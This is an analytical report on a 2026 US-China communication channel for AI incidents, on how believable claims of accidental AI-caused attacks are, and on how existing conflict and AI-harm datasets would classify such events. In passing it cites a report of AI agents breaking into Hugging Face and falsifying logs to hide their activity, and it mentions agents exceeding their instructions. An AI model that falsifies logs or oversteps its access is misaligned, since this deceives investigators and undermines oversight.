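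The two governments described the channel in almost the same words but used different names for the technology. The White House wrote "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to use the new term. However, *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, also used "AI-related incidents". Both governments also announced a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November.

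Neither government defined what counts as an incident. InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, reported in *US and China agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents* (2026) that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what information the two sides would share. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent later described prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models, but it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

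The examples that officials and experts gave were mostly civilian. Sing Tao Daily's *China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) linked the hotline to runaway AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own and exceed their instructions. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different thresholds:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested notification when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
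- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example if an accidental cyberattack by an AI system shut down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wanted any incident affecting nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly.

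Triolo's threshold depends on what the software did, so it could apply to an error before anyone is hurt. Chan's depends on the damage, so it would cover the dead fishermen but not a close call such as the planned boarding of the Chinese ship. Governments have the least reason to report close calls voluntarily, since the rival may never find out about them. But if they share only the errors that did harm, each side will learn little about the other's checks.

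A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He added that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. With military systems, the armed forces may know at once but refuse to tell the officials who run the channel.

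It is unclear whether either defence ministry has a role in the AI dialogue. The first round took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the dialogue, according to United Daily News' *China-US AI dialogue begins* (2026). A finance ministry can pass on a message about a rogue program at an AI company, but after a drone has sunk a boat, the message has to reach officers who are deciding whether to shoot.

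A notice can easily fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews.

A communication channel also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

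### What followed in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about the safety risks of AI and for lasting human control over it, but does not mention the incident channel.

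The following day Bessent told CNBC that both sides had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments would still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out.

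The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News. It is unclear whether the session took place or whether the channel is working.

The promise of human involvement would have prevented few of the errors in the earlier cases. People approved the Minab target and planned the boarding of the Chinese ship, and a captain turned the key on the Vincennes. But the promise might limit later excuses, because a government that has told its rival that a person decides on every major operation cannot easily blame a machine for one without admitting that it broke its word. It could still use that excuse for smaller actions, such as a single shot by a patrol drone, which could start a crisis even though it is hardly a major operation.

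### Unofficial talks and the model of the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security since 2019. The participants do not speak for their governments, so they can discuss ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. In 2020 the leaders of the two groups, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, described discussions about which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. The project later produced a shared glossary of AI terms.

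An agreed list of forbidden targets would make some claims of accident easier to judge. If both governments had ruled out AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command posts, any such attack would be either a breach or an error. The list would be less useful for the fishing boat, since everyone already agrees that navies should not attack fishermen. The glossary addresses the more basic problem of what counts as an incident. United Daily News describes the channel with a Chinese phrase meaning roughly "major sudden events", which suggests a higher threshold than the English word "incidents". Two duty officers who understood the threshold differently might disagree about whether staying silent about an event breached the agreement.

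In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about the machine-learning military systems they deploy. Horowitz thinks the existing American and Chinese talks on maritime incidents could be a starting point. His model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. For example, ships were not to simulate attacks on the other side's vessels. Naval officers from the two countries also met every year to go over what had happened.

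The 1972 agreement suits the problem because it regulates conduct that both sides can see. A captain can tell whether another ship has come too close without knowing anything about its computers. A similar agreement for drones could set minimum distances, require markings on uncrewed vessels and provide a radio frequency for reaching their supervisors. The fishing-boat shooting might still happen, but the rival would know whom to call, and officers on both sides might already have met.

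Such an agreement has drawbacks. If a navy explains how its drones react when another vessel approaches, a rival learns how close it can come without drawing fire and may use this to harass the drones. A system's past conduct at sea is also a poor guide to how it will behave after a software update, so the information would need to be updated regularly. The agreement also would not cover decision aids like Maven or the analyst's chatbot, whose errors affect the outside world only when people act on them.

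### Whether "the machine did it" can be believed

A state that attacked on purpose can also say that its software failed. The value of the claim therefore depends on how much more often honest governments make it than dishonest ones. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of accident after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | accident) ÷ P(evidence | deliberate act)

Suppose that a government starts by thinking an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. The other probabilities here are invented.

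| What the rival sees | Chance of seeing it after an accident | Chance of seeing it after a deliberate act | Resulting chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim of accident | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Notice within an hour | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Silence for two days | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Logs opened to foreign inspectors | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Claiming it was an accident changes the rival's belief very little, because a guilty government would probably say the same. If the rival initially thought an accident only 10 per cent likely, as it might in a tense crisis, the claim would raise this to about 12 per cent, and even opening the logs would raise it only to about 47 per cent. Each row covers one action by itself. The figures cannot simply be multiplied together, because a government that calls quickly is probably also more willing to open its logs.

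The 80 per cent in the table is too high for some attacks. A government that strikes to frighten its rival usually wants the rival to know the strike was deliberate, and claiming an accident would defeat that purpose. The claim is least informative for acts that depend on deniability, such as probing another country's air defences. A government that blames the machine also harms itself, because it admits that the weapon is unreliable and that others like it may malfunction too. Customers might cancel orders, and allies might refuse to let the weapon operate from their bases. A government that accepts such losses is a little more believable than one that only expresses regret.

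The label "mistake" may also fit only part of an incident. China said its balloon in 2023 was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials rejected the claim that it was civilian, but some later thought wind might have carried it over the continental United States instead of its intended area. If so, the surveillance would have been deliberate but the route accidental. The same could be true of an AI-enabled drone if its owner sent it to spy and its navigation software took it over the border by mistake.

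Records from the machine could in principle settle some of this. A drone can store its camera images, the model's classifications and the time of every command, and engineers could run the same model on the same images to see whether it makes the same mistake. These records would be better evidence than the crew's memories, on which the Vincennes inquiry partly relied. But engineers cannot always reproduce an error. NORAD could not repeat the exact failure of November 1979, and a model may give a different answer if its settings include some randomness.

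The larger difficulty is that the suspect owns the records, so it could delete a command or supply a different version of the model. The AI system may also have tampered with the records. VOA cites a Reuters report that AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Those agents were not military systems, but investigators of a military incident can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because no person has edited it.

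Arms-control inspectors had an easier task. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, only one of which a treaty had banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts from either country could check the measurement against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, because methods for explaining what happens inside a model do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. To check a claim of accident, however, inspectors would have to confirm that the model took a boat for an attacker and that nobody had told it to, but not explain why it did. They would also need to know that they had the right model and the original images.

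Honest governments also give wrong explanations. Admiral Crowe gave one after the Vincennes shootdown, and India first blamed a technical malfunction, then a breach of procedure. A rival that compares the first and last accounts may conclude that officials lied, when they had spoken before they knew what happened. Waiting for certainty can take too long. India's inquiry took more than five months, while Pakistan's officers had minutes to decide what to do about the missile.

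### Ways to make the claim more believable

The sender could reduce this problem by separating the notice from the explanation. The first message could say which weapon moved, where it was heading, that nobody had ordered an attack and what the sender was doing to prevent another launch. It would not give a cause. India could have sent such a message while the missile was still being traced, and "technical malfunction" would never have become the official account. But a sender that acts this quickly admits responsibility before its lawyers have looked at the facts, and it may be wrong about the orders if a local commander acted alone. An attacker could also send a false notice to delay the defenders while more missiles were on their way, so the receiver would be unwise to relax its defenses.

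The sender could also visibly stop using the weapon. If the navy in the fishing-boat example recalled all its patrol drones to port, the rival could confirm it by satellite and coastal radar. The recall would hamper a government that had planned a series of attacks, but it would also leave an honest one without its patrols during a crisis, perhaps for weeks. A rival could also try to provoke another error to get the drones withdrawn again. A shorter stand-down in the waters around the incident would disrupt patrols less but convince fewer people.

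A joint inquiry offers the strongest evidence, which is why Pakistan asked for one. India had good reasons to refuse even if its account was true, because inspectors would have learned how its launchers work. For AI-enabled weapons, the logs might reveal the sensors' range and the conditions that prevent the model from firing. Triolo expects the durability of the US-China channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two governments could limit an inquiry to the last few minutes before the shot, or let experts from a third country see the records and report only whether they support the claim. Both governments would have to trust those experts and would need to choose them beforehand, because agreeing on them after people have died would be slow.

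Cryptography can help detect tampering with a drone's log. During a patrol, the drone's computer could regularly send a short digital fingerprint of the log to a neutral office. The fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different fingerprint. If the drone sank a boat on Tuesday, inspectors could check on Friday that the log had not changed since. But they could not tell whether the drone's owner had staged the images or entered a secret order through another system. The regular messages might also show the rival how many drones were on patrol.

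Compensation is easier to arrange, but it usually comes late. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, nearly eight years after the shootdown and without accepting legal liability. A fund that paid within days could be more persuasive evidence that an attack was a mistake, though a rich government that wanted to attack a few boats could treat the payments as a cost of the operation.

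The receiving side can rely less on the explanation by choosing a response that makes sense whether or not the act was deliberate. NATO's extra defences in Poland are an example, and a coastal state could similarly escort its fishing boats for a week before deciding whether to shell a drone base. But a rival that learns that "accidents" go unpunished has a reason to arrange more of them, and each one may look too small to justify a war. The receiver could announce that it will demand payment or a withdrawal after every incident, whatever the cause. That would remove most of the benefit of lying, but it would also penalise honest governments for accidents and might make them slower to report the next one.

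## How existing coding schemes would record these events

Researchers, armed forces and monitoring groups already use written rules to classify disputes between states, military mishaps and cases of harm from AI. They have to decide whether an event belongs in their records and whose act it was, and both decisions are hard when a weapon fires by mistake. The two main crisis datasets cover the years of the missile-warning failures and the Vincennes shootdown, but they end in 2014 and 2021, so for later cases we can only work out how their rules would apply.

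### Disputes between states

The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) dataset lists occasions since 1816 on which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Whether an accident counts depends on the wording of the definition. Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, require acts that are "deliberate, overt, government-sanctioned, and government-directed", a requirement they credit to a 1984 article. They explain that it assumes states choose their targets deliberately. The dataset's official page, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, quotes a later definition from Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996), in *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992*, which requires the force to be "explicitly directed towards" another state's government, officials, forces, property or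 territory.

The 1996 definition implies intent without using the word "deliberate", because a state can hardly direct a missile explicitly at its neighbour if nobody meant to launch it. Either wording would exclude India's BrahMos launch if the coder accepts that it was an accident. A coder who had only the radar track, which showed the missile turning towards Pakistan, might still record it as an attack.

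Leaving out an accident can change which state is recorded as the initiator. Maoz and colleagues treat the state that launched the first incident as the initiator. In the invented fishing-boat case, the drone's shot was an accident, so a strict coder would leave it out, count the shelling of the drone base as the first incident, and record the dead fishermen's government as the initiator. A looser coder would include the shot and record the drone's owner as the initiator of a dispute it never meant to start. The boat causes a further difficulty because it belonged to private citizens, but a substantial minority of the dataset's disputes do involve one state acting against another's citizens, whose government sometimes protested.

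Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014*, apply the 1996 rules to single events. Each record gives the date, the two states, one of 20 action codes, a level of hostility and an estimate of military deaths. No field covers the cause of the event or whether anyone had made a mistake. Applied to the real cases, their codes would probably produce these entries:

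| Event | Probable entry | Missing from the entry |
|---|---|---|
| American alert, June 1980 | Nuclear alert by the United States, aimed at the Soviet Union | The faulty chip and the false warning |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Attack by the United States on Iran, no military deaths | The belief that the airliner was a fighter; 290 civilian deaths |
| BrahMos launch, 2022 | None, or a border violation or attack by India | The crew's breach of procedure |
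| Minab strike, 2026 | Attack by the United States on Iran, no military deaths | The outdated target record; more than 150 deaths |
| Planned boarding of the Chinese ship, 2026 | None | The whole event |

The word "deliberate" therefore excludes a weapon that fires by itself but includes people's deliberate responses to a machine's error. Officers at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980. If a coder judged the alert overt and directed at the Soviet Union, the record would show an American display of force but not the false alarm about a Soviet attack that prompted it. Rogers also fired deliberately, so the Vincennes shootdown would be coded like any other attack on Iran.

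The Chinese ship case would be excluded for two reasons. The preparations were not overt, as far as anyone outside the US military knows. Gibler and Miller also leave out any action whose month they cannot establish, and CNN's account dates this one only to the spring. A coder who relied on the mistaken date of 26 September in later articles would wrongly treat the month as known. If troops had boarded the ship, the code would have been "seizure", which has the same hostility level as an attack.

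The dataset omits these deaths because it is meant to count only military battle-deaths. Gibler and Miller warn against using deaths to identify dangerous confrontations. They classify the Cuban missile crisis as a confrontation without fatalities, though it could have led to a world war, and they have also coded clashes over stray goats and mules.

### Crises as leaders saw them

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project defines a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's "highest-level decision-makers" perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1990, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*). The project's *Version 16* covers 512 crises between 1918 and 2021.

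This definition suits the fishing-boat case much better. The project records crises separately for each government, so the trigger would be the drone's shot for the fishermen's government and the shelling for the drone's owner. Neither act has to be deliberate. The coder would capture the two governments' opposing views of who started it, which the MID rules reduce to one. But the misclassification would go unrecorded here too, because the trigger is the event leaders faced, not its cause.

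The words "highest-level" in the project's definition of a crisis exclude most false alarms. In November 1979 fighters took off in response to a false alarm, but it reportedly did not reach America's top leaders at the time, so the event was not a crisis in the project's sense. If President Carter had heard of the alarm and believed it, the event would have been a crisis, and the coder would have had to record a trigger even though no Soviet official had done anything. The Minab strike would probably not count as a new crisis either, because during a war the project looks for an adverse change in the military balance, and the destruction of a school did not alter it.

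Two companion datasets fit these events more closely. One identifies crises in which only one side believed it was in a crisis; Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found 109 of these between 1918 and 1994. A navy that did not yet know its drone had sunk a fishing boat could easily be the unaware side. The other contains 86 near crises, in which leaders saw a threat and had limited time to respond but did not think fighting had become more likely. Pakistan's response to the BrahMos missile might belong there, depending on how seriously its leaders considered firing back.

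Accidents can mislead researchers who interpret triggers as messages. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) describe the opening moves of a crisis as "rich in signals" and expect a violent trigger to make a violent response more likely. A misfire is not a message from the weapon's owner, though the rival may well interpret it as one. Including the misfire as a violent trigger is therefore reasonable in a study of how defenders respond to what they see, but an error in a study of what challengers intend.

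A dataset that doesn't separate accidental triggers from deliberate ones may still give nearly correct averages over hundreds of crises. In an invented example, defenders answered 57 of 95 deliberate violent triggers with violence, or 60 per cent. Adding five accidental violent triggers that no defender answered with violence lowers the rate only to 57 per cent. But the dataset would be nearly useless for studying the five accidents, because nothing in a trigger's entry would show that it was accidental.

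### The Pentagon's rules for weapons and mishaps

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, defines "failure" broadly in its January 2023 edition. A system fails if it cannot do what its designers or users intended, whether because of human error, faulty code, enemy interference or an unforeseen situation. The patrol drone's misidentification of a fishing boat as an attacker would count as a failure, even if every component worked. If the drone had fired because the boat had entered a closed zone, as its orders required, that would not be a failure.

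The fishing boat also fits the Directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which depends on what commanders or operators intended to target. The Minab school is harder to classify because the planners meant to hit that building but also seem to have meant to hit a naval facility. The strike counts as unintended only if their intention is described as hitting a naval facility.

The Directive deals with weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. The usual justification for leaving this software out is that a person still makes the decision, which they call a flawed presumption because the software has already shaped the choice by the time the person sees it. The published accounts of Minab support them to some extent, since officers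 approved a target that Maven had recommended and some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data. A record organised by the Directive's definitions would show that the Tomahawk worked but would have no entry for Maven.

Their list of ways in which decision aids fail also has gaps. They mention outdated data as a danger, but an old database entry fits neither of their categories of technical failure, which are deliberate tampering and misalignment (software pursuing something other than what its users want). They also put escalatory advice under misalignment, although the war games suggest that a model can recommend escalation because it is following its instructions. Their proposal that the Pentagon should require readable logs would help with both problems, however they are classified.

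When an aircraft crashes, military investigators can use the Defense Department's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. It sorts the causes into four levels: what the operator did, the conditions at the time, supervision and the wider organisation. In Version 7.0, investigators can record a machine's wrong output under conditions, which include a code for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation.

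The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado fits this scheme quite well. The crew's decision to fire belongs at the first level, and the software's classification of the aircraft as a missile belongs among the conditions. The rote training and the warning that never reached the instructors belong at the upper levels. An investigator could record all of them without choosing one as the real cause.

The scheme is less suited to a weapon that acts alone. It treats the machine as part of the surroundings in which a person made a mistake, so an investigator coding the drone's shot would tend to put the lieutenant's failure to abort at the first level and record the misclassification as a condition behind it. The automation code also does not distinguish a gap in the training data from a bad model or a confusing screen. Because the scheme is meant for mishaps, a strike that hit its aim point, as at Minab,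 would probably go to another kind of inquiry.

### Minab in the OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, and an AI hazard as one in which it could plausibly do so. Because indirect harm counts, the Minab strike could qualify as an incident even if Maven only passed on an old classification.

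One entry in the OECD's monitor, *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks*, does not follow these definitions. It combines the deaths in Iran with a contract for software that detects mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The summary attributes more than 160 civilian deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". The explanation below it covers only the mine contract, states that there was no actual harm and labels the whole entry a hazard. But the entry lists death among the types of harm.

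The page labels both the summary and the explanation as AI-written, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official views. The mistake still matters to anyone who uses the data. A search for incidents would miss the entry, and a search for deaths would return it with the wrong cause. "Target recognition" suggests that software mistook an image of a school for a military site, but officials described an outdated database entry. An engineer who relied on the monitor would retrain an image classifier and leave the outdated entries in the database.

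The hazard label is also very broad. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship did no harm, so it too would be labeled a hazard, as would the signing of a contract for mine-detection software. A government that wanted to learn from close calls would have to separate them from the other hazards by hand.

### Mechanisms of harm

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of press reports, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm. Hoffmann derived them from more than 200 of the database's incidents and tested them on a random sample of another 200. Three of the six are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on the AI system. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human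 oversight and integration harm, which arises when a working system causes damage because it does not suit its setting.

Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if there is a "direct link" between the system's behaviour and the harm. A human decision in between does not break the link. In one of her cases, voice-recognition software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings from an English test as suspicious. Human reviewers confirmed more than half of these as invalid, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. Minab would therefore meet the direct-link requirement if the school was on the list for the first day because Maven recommended it, but not if the staff would have chosen it anyway.

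Hoffmann puts AI used for military targeting under harm by design, because the developer and the user intend it to do harm. This is true of Maven in general, but the category doesn't distinguish a strike on a missile launcher from a strike on a school. She acknowledges that systems built to do harm can also do unintended harm, that several mechanisms can operate at once, and that intention is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle. A coder who applied these caveats would record Minab as both harm by design and a failure of human oversight. The UN mission's finding of recklessness would fall between her two columns.

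Her remedies for "harm by design" are better than the label. She recommends clear rules on when to rely on AI, named responsibilities, and independent bodies that can investigate. These are close to what was missing at Minab, where the teams for reducing civilian harm had lost most of their staff.

Two of her other categories fit the remaining cases well. The drone's shot at the fishing boat was an AI failure followed by a failure of oversight. Hoffmann's evidence on driver-assistance systems suggests why the lieutenant should not be blamed alone for the oversight failure. American road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. The lieutenant had eight seconds, but she too was only supervising a machine that acted by itself. Integration harm is the closest category in any of these schemes to a model that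 gives harsh advice in a crisis without malfunctioning.

The database depends on journalists, so it contains what reporters find out and consider worth publishing. No set of categories can fix this. The false report about the Chinese ship became public only because people talked to CNN months later. A similar error that an analyst caught before any aircraft took off would probably never appear in the database.

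### The military gate in the 2026 escalation criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor takes each event through a series of gates to reach one of three results: escalate, alert or discard. The first gate removes events that AI did not help to cause, and the second removes those outside the scope of existing rules. Later gates deal with the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, and near misses.

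Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, including Israel's use of Lavender and The Gospel, two AI systems for identifying targets. They discarded that case at the second gate because it was military. Their framework has no exclusions of its own and uses those that regulators have already made, which differ between jurisdictions.

Wherever a military exclusion applies, every AI-triggered military incident is a discard, however many people died. The order of the gates is important here. Suppose that an assessor takes the Chinese ship through the criteria without the exclusion:

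- AI was probably a cause.
- None of the conditions for immediate escalation applies. These cover AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model and a developer's loss of control over one.
- There was no harm to grade.
- At the last gate, the event was a near miss whose cause could affect other systems, because one of CNN's sources knew of similar fabrications in other agencies.

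Without the exclusion, the result would be an alert. With it, the assessor stops at the second step, before reaching the one for near misses. The outcome, "discard", officially means that no international response is needed, yet the United States and China have agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It is also unclear whether that channel covers military systems, so a military error could fall outside both the scheme and the channel.

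The first gate could also exclude missed detections. In another test case, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the user later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues excluded the case because AI was a possible means of detection rather than part of the chain of causes. Palantir could make a similar argument about Maven's failure to flag an old entry, but this would not fully exclude the Minab case, because Maven also recommended the target.

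The criteria leave out the actor's intention because, according to Gomez and colleagues, assessors can rarely determine it at the start and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. They cite the international health rules, under which governments report certain outbreaks whether the cause is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intention is sensible for a first notice after a drone has sunk a boat, but it does not help the rival government decide how to respond.

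### The case for narrow rules

Most of these schemes were designed for purposes other than classifying incidents by cause. The MID researchers, for example, wanted to study how states threaten and fight one another across two centuries. They work from newspapers, archives and histories, which often report that ships exchanged fire but not who fired first. Gibler and Miller use the code "clash" for that situation. If coders cannot tell who fired first, they will rarely be able to tell whether a sensor, a display or an officer was at fault.

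Scholars disagree about even fairly simple facts. Before one update in 2007, they had questioned the coding of nearly 150 disputes, and the Correlates of War Project changed the coding of 74. Most of the other questions came from people who had misread the rules. A field for the cause of each event would have produced many more disagreements and many entries marked "unknown".

Coders are also more likely to agree on a whole record when the form is short. Suppose that two coders agree on any single judgement 90 per cent of the time and that their disagreements are independent. They will agree on 90 per cent of records if each needs one judgement, but on only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) if each needs five. This is a stronger reason to avoid combining five judgements into one label than to avoid recording them. If each judgement has its own field, a researcher can use the fields on which coders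 agree and ignore the rest.

Narrow rules suit the AI schemes for similar reasons. Hoffmann assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, because outsiders seldom know what developers intended. Civilian regulators leave out military systems partly because they have no power to demand the logs. An assessor who had to grade a secret strike from press reports might do worse than one who admitted that the case could not be graded.

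This defence does not cover the OECD's entry on Minab, which contradicts the monitor's own definitions, or people who use a dataset to study something it leaves out. A researcher who searched the MID data for accidental missile launches might find almost none, because the coders followed instructions to exclude them, and conclude that such launches hardly ever happen.
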